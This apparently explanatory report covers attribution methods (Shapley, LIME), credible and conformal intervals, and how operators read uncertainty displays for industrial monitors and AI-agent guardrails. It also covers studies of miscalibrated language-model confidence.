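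The software makes thousands of altered copies of the input, runs the complex model on each, and fits a weighted linear formula to the results. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. For the compressor's risk, with samples very close to the actual readings, the fit would give slopes of about 0.14 per mm/s and 0.014 per °C. These slopes describe how the risk changes around the present readings, whereas Shapley values divide the difference between the current risk and a baseline among the inputs.

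Someone also has to choose the size of the neighbourhood. At 75 °C, one more mm/s adds about 0.03 to the compressor's risk at 3 mm/s and about 0.20 at 7 mm/s, so a straight line fits only a short stretch of the curve. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may curve so sharply, even close to the input, that no linear explanation is faithful. They suggest measuring how well the explanation fits the samples and showing the result to the user, which seems to be the minimum a safety display should do.

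Producing a reason can also take too long. On a laptop in 2016, LIME took under three seconds to explain a prediction made by a thousand decision trees, but about ten minutes to explain one made by an image-recognition network. Computers are faster now, but the operator may still have to act before the reason is ready.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) objects that challenging a LIME or SHAP explanation means challenging an approximation of the model, not the model itself. This is true of LIME, which fits a separate surrogate model. The objection applies less well to exact Shapley values, which are calculated using only the real model's outputs, though for hypothetical inputs.

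### Rationales from a language model

A guardrail for an AI agent may not have a short list of numerical inputs whose contributions to a decision can be measured. The guardrail in Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan's tests receives the user's instruction, a screenshot with a structured description of the interface, and the agent's proposed action. A language model that judges the action can also write a reason in ordinary words.

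*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes a guardrail model that gives a rationale with its verdict on an agent's run. The model also sorts unsafe runs by where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm could follow. These labels are more useful to an operator than "unsafe" alone, because a malicious instruction hidden in a file and a careless command by the agent need different responses.

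A language model produces its rationale the way it produces any other text, one piece at a time, with each piece depending on the text so far. A rationale written after the verdict can't have caused it, so it is a reconstruction. If the rationale comes first, it can influence the verdict, but it still isn't a full record of what did. A later section covers whether such rationales match what drove the decision. The operator can at least check the facts a rationale cites. If the guardrail blocks an action because "this folder contains an internal file", the operator can open the folder.

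### Inputs that move together

Attributions become ambiguous when inputs are correlated. Suppose engineers mount a second vibration sensor on the compressor's bearing and the two sensors always agree, but the monitor's formula uses only the original one. It is then unclear how much of the stop to attribute to the new sensor.

The answer depends on how the software fills in a missing input. Sarpong and Commey distinguish an interventional method, which uses baseline values regardless of the other inputs, from a conditional one, which uses the values expected given the inputs that are present. Under the interventional method, the new sensor contributes nothing because the formula ignores it. Under the conditional method, knowing either sensor's reading is as good as knowing both, so the two split the 2.4 and get 1.2 each. If temperature varies independently of vibration, it still contributes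 1.2, so all three inputs tie and vibration is no longer the main reason.

Both results are valid. The interventional one describes the formula, but to compute it the software has to run the model on pairs of readings that never occur, such as 6 and 3 mm/s from the same bearing. The conditional one describes the information in the readings, but it gives credit to a sensor that the monitor doesn't use. An operator who wants to know which faulty sensor could have caused the stop needs the interventional result.

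Even mild correlation between inputs may make explanations less accurate. In *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino (2026) generated data with 50 inputs from a known linear formula and compared the inputs' true order of importance with the rankings from four explanation methods. Over 500 runs, agreement was close to perfect when the inputs were independent. When the typical correlation was about 0.2, median rank agreement mostly fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, where 1 is perfect, and agreement was negative in some runs. The rankings are for whole models, not single decisions. Some of the errors may also come from the fitted models, because the explanations were compared with the formula that generated the data. Cickovic and Serafino suggest grouping related inputs and explaining the group, which restores vibration's 2.4 in the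 compressor example.

An input can get a large attribution without being a sign of danger. Bearings run hotter on warm days, so a model might subtract the air temperature from the bearing temperature. The air temperature would then contribute to the score, although warm air doesn't mean a failing bearing. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, list this effect, called statistical suppression, among the possible causes of high attributions. In the deep learning models they trained, attributions depended on how strongly a feature stood out, not on how informative it was about the outcome.

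### Disagreement about the same decision

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a neural network that predicted reoffending from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs put fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words in the same position. For images, however, two of the methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, agreed closely on which patches mattered. When the researchers showed practitioners pairs of conflicting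 explanations, in 86% of responses the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Some of this disagreement has an innocent cause. Two of the six methods use the model's slope and the slope multiplied by the input, and Krishna and colleagues found that these two consistently disagreed on the reoffending data. The compressor's log-odds show how that can happen:

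| What the display reports | Vibration | Temperature | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.8 per mm/s | 0.08 per °C | Vibration |
| Slope × reading | 4.8 | 6.0 | Temperature |
| Contribution against 3 mm/s and 60 °C | 2.4 | 1.2 | Vibration |
| Contribution against 5 mm/s and 60 °C | 0.8 | 1.2 | Temperature |

Every row is correct arithmetic on the same formula. The slopes aren't even in the same units, so ranking them makes little sense.

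Newer work finds the same problem. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit-risk models, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important inputs overall, but LIME's top input ranked only eleventh in SHAP. The paper warns against averaging the two rankings, because the average doesn't represent a consensus. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applies the same explanation method to different models and finds that models can agree on a prediction but differ in their attributions. A plant that replaces its monitor with an equally accurate one may therefore see different reasons for the same stops.

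*XALIGN* (2026) takes agreement between explanation methods as evidence that an explanation isn't an artefact of one technique, and disagreement as a sign that an analyst should look more closely. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) cautions that two methods can agree without either being faithful to the model. Both points seem right, but the caution matters more for a safety display, since methods that alter inputs in the same unrealistic way may share errors. Conflicting charts would not help an operator whose machine has stopped, so it is better for developers to compare methods beforehand, choose one and its baseline, and use them consistently.

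### Can an attribution show that a decision was wrong?

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that popular explanation methods can't show whether a decision is correct. They call a decision correct relative to its inputs if the true probability, given those inputs, is on the same side of the threshold as the model's estimate. They have in mind the people affected by decisions, such as a loan applicant who wants a refusal overturned.

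The usual hope is that a person will notice when an explanation conflicts with common sense. LIME might reveal, for instance, that asking for a larger loan raises the chance of approval. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even if common sense is right and LIME's surrogate fits well enough, such a conflict shows only that the model's probabilities are wrong somewhere near the applicant. Counterfactual explanations and anchors can go slightly further and show that some nearby decision is wrong. None of the three methods shows that this applicant's decision is wrong, and since most models have errors somewhere, the finding is weak.

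The same reasoning applies to a machine. Suppose a more complex monitor estimates a risk of 0.25 at 5.5 mm/s and 0.23 at 6 mm/s. An engineer would be right to object, because more vibration can't make a bearing safer. But if the true risks are 0.20 and 0.23, the error is in the estimate at 5.5 mm/s, and the estimate at 6 mm/s, where the machine was stopped, is correct. Stopping was also right at either reading, because all four figures are above the 0.10 threshold for stopping.

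A plausible attribution doesn't prove that the decision was right. If the vibration sensor reads 6 mm/s when the bearing's true vibration is 4.5, "mainly vibration" accurately describes what the original monitor did, but the stop was still a mistake. Developers can also make attributions hide a factor the model relies on.

The proofs cover counterfactuals, LIME and anchors. Freiesleben and colleagues assess Shapley values only in a footnote, where they argue that one version is even less suitable because it relies on predictions for inputs far from the actual case. They haven't proved that the conclusion extends to all attributions, though this is plausible.

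*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats explanations as signals to use alongside other ways of debugging and validating a model. Explanations can be good for finding faults in the model as a whole. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that distinguished Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94% accuracy, and found that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion.

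For a single decision, Freiesleben and colleagues propose three other checks, which carry over well to operators:

- **Equally good models.** Developers can train many models that differ only in choices such as the random seed. Suppose 30 out of 100 would have let the compressor run. If stopping was right, those 30 are wrong, and if it wasn't, the other 70 are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this case, assuming the readings are correct.
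- **Wrong input values.** The operator corrects a reading and runs the model again. At 4.5 mm/s, the monitor would not have stopped the machine.
- **Evidence the model didn't have.** A fitter's note that the sensor came loose, or an inspection of the bearing, can overrule the estimate.

An operator is better able than a loan applicant to use the last two, because the operator can inspect the machine. An attribution can still save time by suggesting which of 200 sensors to check first, but the operator has to do the check to find out whether the stop was a mistake.

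## How is a credible interval for a risk computed, and what does it leave out?

The compressor's monitor gives a single risk, 0.23, but the weights in its formula are estimates from past bearing failures. Different records would have produced different weights and a different risk. A credible interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. To compute one, engineers start with a prior distribution, which gives the probabilities of the possible values before the data come in, and update it with Bayes' rule.

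### From a prior to a posterior

The shutdown valve that stuck in 2 of 100 tests is easier to start with, because only its failure rate is unknown. Suppose for a moment that the rate can only be 1%, 3% or 10%, and that engineers thought these equally likely before the tests. Bayes' rule is:

posterior probability of a rate = (prior probability × likelihood) / (sum of the same product over all rates)

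The likelihood of a failure rate r is the probability of getting the actual test results if r is the true rate. For exactly 2 failures in 100 tests, that probability is 4,950 × r² × (1 − r)⁹⁸, where 4,950 is the number of ways to pick 2 tests out of 100.

| Rate | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1/3 | 0.185 | 0.062 | 0.45 |
| 3% | 1/3 | 0.225 | 0.075 | 0.55 |
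| 10% | 1/3 | 0.0016 | 0.0005 | 0.004 |

The tests have almost ruled out 10% but can hardly separate 1% from 3%.

A real failure rate can be any number between 0 and 1, so a curve replaces the table. If every rate was equally likely beforehand, the height of the posterior curve at rate r is proportional to r² × (1 − r)⁹⁸. The usual 95% credible interval leaves 2.5% of the probability below it and 2.5% above it. For the valve, this is the interval from 0.6% to 7% given earlier.

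The prior can change the interval a lot. Suppose the engineers also have 400 earlier tests of the same type of valve, with 4 failures, and decide to count them as evidence about this one. The interval narrows to between 0.6% and 2.6%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how similar the valves are, which the engineers can't determine from the 100 new tests alone.

The compressor's formula has three unknowns: a constant and two weights. Engineers choose a prior for them, and the likelihood is the probability that the formula gives to all the recorded bearing outcomes. The posterior has no simple formula, so software draws samples from it, usually with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). This is a random walk that visits each set of values in proportion to its posterior probability.

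In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) took the same kind of formula with a single input and drew 100 samples from the posterior of its two weights. Each sample gave a slightly different curve from the input to a probability. They then refitted the formula to 100 randomly resampled versions of the data, a technique called the bootstrap, and got a very similar set of curves. Their proof that the two approaches agree for large datasets assumes that the formula has the right shape.

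### The compressor's interval

For each sampled set of weights, the software works out the log-odds of failure at 6 mm/s and 75 °C. Suppose these log-odds follow a normal distribution with mean −1.2 and standard deviation 0.5. Since 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean, the interval is:

lower end: −1.2 − 1.96 × 0.5 = −2.18, a risk of 0.102

upper end: −1.2 + 1.96 × 0.5 = −0.22, a risk of 0.445

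The software can convert the ends of the interval directly from log-odds to risks because the risk always rises with the log-odds. The threshold of 0.10 corresponds to log-odds of −2.20, which is 1.99 standard deviations below the mean, so the probability that the risk exceeds the threshold is about 98%.

With fewer records, the standard deviation might be 1.0:

| | Standard deviation 0.5 | Standard deviation 1.0 |
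|---|---|---|
| 95% credible interval for the risk | 0.10 to 0.45 | 0.04 to 0.68 |
| Probability that the risk is above 0.10 | 98% | 84% |
| Posterior median | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Posterior mean | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Expected cost of a restart | 24,000 | 27,000 |
| Value of learning the exact risk | about 30 | about 540 |

The monitor uses the posterior median, 0.23. Strictly, it should use the mean, because the expected cost of a restart is 100,000 times the risk averaged over the posterior. The mean is higher than the median because the posterior stretches further above 0.23 than below it.

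The stop costs 10,000, so it remains the better choice in both columns, though this may surprise an operator who sees the wider interval extend well below the threshold. If the risk is really 0.04, keeping the machine off wastes 6,000, but if it is 0.68, restarting costs 58,000 more than stopping. A rule such as "restart if the interval includes 0.10" would therefore be expensive here.

The width does affect whether further investigation pays. Imagine a check that reveals the exact risk at these readings, though not whether this particular bearing will fail. It helps only if the risk turns out to be below 0.10, because only then would the operator restart the machine. If the operator were already certain of 0.23, the check would be worth nothing. Averaged over the posterior, it saves about 30 with the narrow interval and about 540 with the wide one. (The earlier inspection, which shows whether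 the bearing will fail, is worth about 7,600 and 7,300. These figures are slightly below the 7,700 calculated from a fixed risk of 0.23, because a higher mean risk makes it less likely that the operator can restart.)

Closer to the threshold, the width of the interval can change the decision itself. At 4.5 mm/s the median is 0.083, so the monitor lets the machine run. With a standard deviation of 1.0, however, the mean is 0.11, and stopping has the lower expected loss. The 4.7 mm/s in the counterfactual explanation is also approximate, because the weights are uncertain.

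### Credible, confidence, prediction and conformal

Several kinds of range look the same on a screen, although the 95% means something different in each.

| Range | What it is meant to contain | What the 95% means | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible interval | An unknown quantity, such as a failure rate | The quantity is in this range with 95% probability | The prior, the model and the data |
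| Confidence interval | An unknown quantity | 95% of such intervals, from repeated samples, would contain it | The model of how the data arise |
| Prediction interval | A future observation | The observation falls in the range with 95% probability | The model, and the prior if there is one |
| Conformal prediction set | A future observation | At least 95% of new cases, on average, fall in their sets | New cases resembling the calibration cases |

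Wilson's method, a common way to compute confidence intervals, gives 0.6% to 7% for the valve, the same as the credible interval after rounding. It needs no prior, but it doesn't give the probability that the true rate is in this particular range. A 95% confidence level means that about 95% of the intervals the method produces from repeated samples should contain the true rate. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) tests several such methods by drawing many random samples from a population with a known rate and calculating the share of intervals that contain it, called the coverage.

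A prediction interval gives a range for future observations. For example, the valve has a 96% probability of sticking at most once in the next 10 tests. The compressor will either fail or not in its next observation, so at a risk of 0.23, a 95% prediction interval has to include both outcomes. That wouldn't help the operator, so a range for the risk itself is more useful.

Conformal prediction corrects the ranges of any model by checking them against past cases. Suppose a model predicts tomorrow's bearing temperature as a range, and the developers have 99 earlier days to compare it with. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, set out the usual steps:

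1. For each past day, record how far the actual temperature fell outside the predicted range, using a negative number if it fell inside.
2. Sort the 99 distances and take the 95th smallest.
3. Extend every new range by that distance at both ends.

If the distance is 3 °C, a predicted range of 70 to 80 °C becomes 67 to 83 °C. This works because the distance for a new day of the same kind as the others is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, however poor the original model was.

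The guarantee holds only on average, so the ranges might cover nearly every cool day and miss many hot ones. It also fails when new cases differ from the old ones. The agent guardrail DreamGuard uses the same ranking argument to set its HOLD threshold, and Lin and colleagues found that false alarms were more frequent on all three benchmarks they had not used to calibrate it.

Anyone who reports coverage should also report width, because very wide intervals easily achieve high coverage. In *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (2026), conformal intervals for the gap between two groups contained the true value in 98 of 100 test cases, but they were about 0.94 wide, too wide to show whether a gap was close to zero. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) applied conformal prediction to multiple-choice questions with a coverage target of 90%.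 Coverage was close to 90%, but the prediction sets contained more than half of the answer options, and around nine in ten for one model working in Arabic.

### Approximations for neural networks

A neural network can have millions of weights or more, which usually makes proper posterior sampling too slow. Developers use cheaper substitutes, three of which appear in *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a paper on identifying molecules:

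- **Deep ensemble.** The developers train five copies of the network from different random starting weights and take the spread of their answers as the uncertainty.
- **Dropout sampling.** Dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of a network during training. The developers leave it on afterwards, run the same input 50 times and use the spread of the results.
- **Laplace approximation.** The developers train one network and put a normal distribution around its weights, in this case only those of the last layer. The distribution is narrow where a small change in a weight would make the fit much worse. They then draw 50 sets of weights and compute an answer from each.

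The substitutes capture different parts of the uncertainty. Jain and Bates show that an ensemble reflects the randomness of training, but not how the answers would change with a different sample of data. In their experiments on neural networks, training randomness was the larger part, which may be why ensembles often do well. But an ensemble can fail for the compressor's formula, which normally has a single best fit to a given set of records. Five training runs would all arrive at the same weights, so the ensemble would have no spread, even if the plant had only 20 records.

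Gibson, Tipton and colleagues (2026), in *Ribbon*, tested these methods on a problem with a known answer. They generated noisy points around a sine curve, trained a very small network on the stretch from −π to π, and measured how much of the true curve fell inside each method's nominal 90% bands. They also tested the bands from 4 to 6, where the network had seen no data.

| Method | Coverage inside the training range | Coverage outside it |
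|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 17.7% | 37.3% |
| Bootstrap refits | 74.1% | 60.5% |
| Dropout sampling | 87.5% | 0% |
| Laplace approximation | 75.3% | 74.5% |
| Ribbon, their own method | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| Posterior sampling by MCMC | 82.3% | 96.2% |

Ribbon estimates how the network's weights would shift if some data points counted for more and others for less, without refitting the network. Gibson and colleagues tuned the width of Ribbon's bands to reach the target coverage, which gave Ribbon an advantage. They also deliberately made the test hard by varying the noise along the curve while the methods assumed it was constant, and they warn against reading the ensemble's score as a general failure. The dropout result is still alarming, because an engineer who tested only inside the training range would have approved bands that missed the curve completely beyond that range.

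The pattern varies by problem. On California house prices, where the intervals also included the noise in individual prices, Gibson and colleagues found that ensembles and dropout did much better and that the Laplace intervals were too wide. In *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared six methods on five datasets, training each method on 50 random subsets of every size they tried. On a dataset about the energy efficiency of buildings, dropout beat ensembles with 50 training examples but lost to them with 200. For concrete strength, 200 examples weren't enough to tell which was better. With 50 examples from their synthetic data, one method's measured coverage varied across subsets with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points.

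This matters for machinery because a plant has few bearing failures to learn from. Its engineers can't choose a method by reputation, and a single coverage test on a small dataset may mislead them.

Testing an interval for a risk is harder still, because nobody observes the true risk, only whether the bearing failed. *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) notes that researchers therefore tend to evaluate such intervals indirectly, for instance by whether they help detect unfamiliar inputs. Gibson and colleagues could count how often the intervals contained the true value only because they had chosen the true curve themselves.

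### What the interval leaves out

The interval of 0.10 to 0.45 covers uncertainty about the three numbers in the formula. It does not account for the possibility that the formula has the wrong form, that the readings are incorrect or that the old records do not apply to the present machine.

If the formula is wrong, more data can make the interval worse. With 25 times as many records, the standard deviation of 0.5 would shrink to about 0.1, and the interval would run from 0.20 to 0.27. Suppose oil pressure, which the formula ignores, is unusually good today and the true risk is 0.12. The new interval would exclude this value, which the original interval contains. Some methods, including Ribbon, allow for a wrong formula when they estimate how much the weights would vary with new data. That can correct the interval's width, but the interval is still centred on the wrong formula's prediction.

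A sensor fault has a similar effect. If the true vibration is 4.5 mm/s, the risk is 0.083, which lies outside the 95% interval. Engineers can include ordinary sensor noise in the calculation. For example, if the true vibration is normally distributed around the reading with a standard deviation of 1 mm/s, the noise contributes a standard deviation of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 to the log-odds. Independent uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total is √(0.5² + 0.8²) ≈ 0.94 and the interval widens to between 0.05 and 0.66. But this allows only for noise of the assumed size, and a sensor that has come loose may be wrong by much more.

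Unfamiliar conditions are the hardest to detect from the interval. For a bearing hotter than any on record, the compressor's interval would normally widen, but the amount would be right only if the straight-line relationship still holds at that temperature. The zero in the dropout row shows how badly an approximation can do beyond its data, so an interval can't replace the warning about untested conditions.

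### Intervals from language models

Some guardrails and assistants use a language model, which a developer can ask for a range or a probability. Several studies have tested whether these numbers are reliable.

Epstein and colleagues asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania, to the nearest power of ten, and to give a range at a chosen confidence level. On average, the 99% ranges contained the right answer about 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level made little difference. For example, GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained 63% of the answers at the 90% level, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. Epstein and colleagues hypothesize that a model answers as if it were drawing on only some of the possible values and leaving out the extremes. The models they tested were small and are now old.

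Newer models have the same problem. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, 400 questions about population statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same company, but letting a model reason for longer did not consistently improve its results.

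Those models had to answer largely from memory. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gave twelve models data and the tools to analyse it, which is closer to how an engineer would work. Each model received an invented story and a table of data, then wrote its own code to estimate how strongly one thing affected another. The researchers knew the true effects because they had generated the data. Of 2,231 nominal 95% intervals, 39% contained the true effect. For GPT-6 Astra, one of the newest models tested, the figure was 46%.

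Coverage depended heavily on the quality of the measurements, falling from 79% with clean data to 29% with the most heavily corrupted data. In 72.5% of the misses, the interval was in roughly the right place but too narrow, and half of these intervals would have needed to be at least 2.7 times as wide. The models mostly used textbook formulas, about equally often when they succeeded and when they failed. In one task, noise had hidden most of a real effect of −0.121, and Claude Fable 5.1 gave an interval of about −0.05 to 0.01. The formula was correct, but the bad readings led to a narrow interval that excluded the real effect, and the same could happen with the compressor.

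Conformal prediction can close much of the gap between an interval's stated and actual coverage. Epstein and colleagues used it to bring coverage close to the stated levels, and Hobor and colleagues did the same for most combinations of model and dataset. Both teams needed similar questions with known answers. To correct a guardrail's estimates this way, a developer would need human-checked past cases from the same kind of work.

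### Stated probabilities

A language model may also attach a single figure to its verdict, such as "90% confident". Calibration alone doesn't make this figure useful, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) explains. The best guardrail in Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan's tests was right about 80% of the time. If it attached "80% confident" to every verdict, it would be calibrated, but the operator couldn't tell which verdicts to doubt. A useful figure must also be higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones, a property called discrimination.

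Language models often fall short on both counts. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) summarises earlier research in which stated confidence mostly fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes small models (3 to 9 billion parameters) that state nearly maximal confidence more than 90% of the time, whether right or wrong. The largest current models may do better.

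Replacing numbers with words doesn't solve the problem. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) finds that language models rank expressions like "unlikely" in much the same order as people do, but are poorly calibrated when they use them.

The most relevant test for operators is a quiz tournament. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) had 23 experienced players answer questions, look at the suggestions and confidence scores of two AI teammates, and then give a final answer. Asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one AI teammate answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. Across the tournament, when the people and the AI disagreed, choosing an answer by the AI's confidence worked about as well as chance. The systems used older models such as GPT-4.1, and quiz questions aren't safety decisions.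 But an operator considering overriding a guardrail is also disagreeing with an AI, so developers should test the confidence figure on such cases before displaying it.

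## How should uncertainty be shown to operators, and how do they read it?

The compressor's estimated risk of 0.23 has a 95% credible interval of 0.10 to 0.45. An operator who sees that range has to interpret it, and even people with statistical training often misread such ranges.

In *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014) gave 120 researchers and 476 students, all in psychology, a fictitious 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.4 for a mean and asked them to mark six statements about it as true or false. All six were false, because a confidence level describes how often the method produces an interval containing the true value, not where the true value lies in a particular case. On average, the researchers accepted 3.45 of the statements, and first-year students, who had never taken a class in statistical inference, accepted 3.51. Only 3%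 of the researchers rejected all six.

Someone answering by coin toss would accept three of the false statements on average, so some of these answers may be guesses rather than firm misconceptions. The survey was also strict, because it counted as false the statement that we can be 95% confident that the mean lies between 0.1 and 0.4, which is how many people would normally describe such an interval. But 86% of the researchers accepted the false statement that the true mean was unlikely to be zero, which is far above chance.

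The psychologists Susan Joslyn and Sonia Savelli found another mistake people make when reading weather forecasts. Some people who saw a range for a single temperature, such as the day's high, thought its ends were that day's high and low. The compressor's operator could make the same mistake and conclude that the risk will move between 10% and 45% over the next 24 hours.

### What a credible interval puts right

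Most of the statements in the survey would be true if the professor had calculated a credible interval that leaves 2.5% of the probability on each side:

| Statement about the interval 0.1 to 0.4 | Researchers who accepted it | True of a 95% credible interval? |
|---|---|---|
| The mean is above 0 with at least 95% probability | 38% | Yes |
| The mean equals 0 with less than 5% probability | 47% | Yes |
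| A mean of exactly 0 is likely to be wrong | 86% | Yes |
| The mean lies in this range with 95% probability | 59% | Yes |
| We can be 95% confident that the mean lies in this range | 55% | Yes |
| In repeated experiments, the mean would fall in this range 95% of the time | 58% | No |

The last statement stays false because the true mean doesn't move. Repeating the experiment would give new data and a new interval.

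This is a good reason to give operators a credible interval, since its natural reading is correct, given the model, the prior and the data. But people can still mistake its ends for the most extreme possible values, and they may also assume that every value inside it is equally likely. A third of the students in a study by Kalinowski, cited by Hoekstra and colleagues, assumed this about confidence intervals.

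That assumption could change what the compressor's operator does. Suppose a second sensor shows that the vibration is really 4.5 mm/s, and the log-odds have the smaller standard deviation of 0.5. The 95% interval for the risk then runs from 3% to 19%. The middle of that range, 11%, is above the 10% limit, so an operator who goes by it would leave the machine off. But lower risks in the range are more probable than higher ones, so the posterior mean is only 9%, which makes restarting the cheaper choice.

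Another error is to treat an interval as a yes-or-no test. Hoekstra and colleagues mention a study in which about 30% of students thought an interval that included zero meant "no effect". An operator who restarts the compressor whenever the interval includes the 10% limit makes the same mistake.

### Understanding, confidence and decisions

An operator may understand an uncertainty range without feeling confident, or feel confident and decide badly. Researchers therefore need to measure understanding, confidence and decisions separately.

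In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) gave 16 hospital staff a prototype that forecast patients' care needs and staff absences. Twelve were ward managers or assistant managers, who plan shifts, and four were nurses. Each used two displays, one with a plain forecast line and one that added a shaded band around the line to show a 95% prediction interval.

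Participants rated their confidence in their decisions at 5.00 out of 7 without the band and 3.94 with it. A version that also showed how earlier forecasts had turned out scored 4.44, which was not significantly different from either.

Rollwagen and colleagues tested participants' understanding by asking them to pick out days on a display. They scored the answers from 0 to 1, subtracting for wrong or missed days. Participants scored about 0.95 when picking the days that needed action, whichever display they had, but between 0.28 and 0.50 when picking the days with the highest or lowest uncertainty. Many looked for the band's highest or lowest point instead of its widest or narrowest. They made this mistake even though a note on the screen explained how to read the band.

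Planners should be less sure of an uncertain forecast, but these planners lost confidence because of a band that many of them had misread. Their confidence had no significant relation to how well they answered the questions common to all the displays. The band didn't significantly change those answers either, though a study of 16 people could easily miss a moderate effect.

One participant asked what to do with the uncertainty. Another's answer was to plan extra staff for days when the forecast of absences was very uncertain. Operators who are shown only an uncertainty band have to work out that response themselves.

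### Confidence scores

The best evidence that uncertainty information can help professionals comes from a flight simulator study. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, gave 30 instructor pilots a neural-network aid for detecting and handling ice on the aircraft. Fifteen pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other fifteen saw continual updates of its confidence. Each pilot flew 28 approaches.

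The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2020), online workers guessed people's income bracket from census data with the help of an AI model. According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), the workers accepted the model's suggestion more often when its confidence was high, but their decisions were no better. The cases that were hard for the model were also hard for the workers.

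That probably explains much of the difference between the two experiments. A pilot who doubts the aid can watch how the aircraft responds, whereas someone guessing incomes has nothing else to check. The compressor's operator is closer to the pilot, because an inspection can resolve questions that the monitor leaves open.

People will also follow a confidence score that carries no information. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 paid participants from the online platform Prolific to consider an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. Each verdict came with a certainty percentage, and participants could open two documents the system had used. The claims were selected so that high-certainty verdicts were wrong as often as low-certainty ones. Participants still used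 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and only 47% of the low-certainty ones.

The experiment mainly compared two kinds of explanation. One group read reasons for the verdict, and another read reasons for the certainty, such as passages in the documents that contradicted each other. The remaining participants got only a sentence repeating the verdict and the percentage.

| What participants read | Correct verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used |
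|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71% | 32% |
| Neither | 73% | 36% |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, nor were the differences in confidence or trust. Some participants found the explanations of certainty contradictory or confusing. The documents seem to have mattered more, since participants said they used them in 68% of their decisions and the certainty percentage in only 31%. This may be why the type of explanation made little difference.

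The percentage was hard to interpret. In one example, the system judged a claim about windmills to be false "with 31% certainty". The figure came from entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's probabilities were, and was not the probability that the verdict was right. A reader who took it for that probability could reasonably conclude that the claim was probably true. A safety display should leave out such a figure, or at least not present it as a percentage.

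### Hedges and other words

Words are quicker to read than numbers, but people disagree about what the words mean. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90%. When the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked readers to interpret sentences from the panel's reports, many gave much lower figures. Operators who read "failure likely" may also disagree about how probable the failure is.

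A language model can also hedge, for example by starting an answer with "I'm not sure, but". An experiment by Poelitz and colleagues shows why the placement of such hedges matters. They had 210 people judge recorded moves from a puzzle game in which an AI model chose a piece from a human partner's description. The partner couldn't see which piece the model had placed, and neither could most participants.

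With the model's original messages, participants accepted 78% of the wrong moves and couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. The researchers then added precise descriptions of the pieces to the messages and hedged the moves they knew to be wrong. Participants then accepted 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the right ones.

A real system can't reliably identify its own wrong moves, so in another condition the researchers placed the hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, which distinguished wrong moves from right ones only slightly better than chance. Participants deferred to these hedges but didn't make better decisions.

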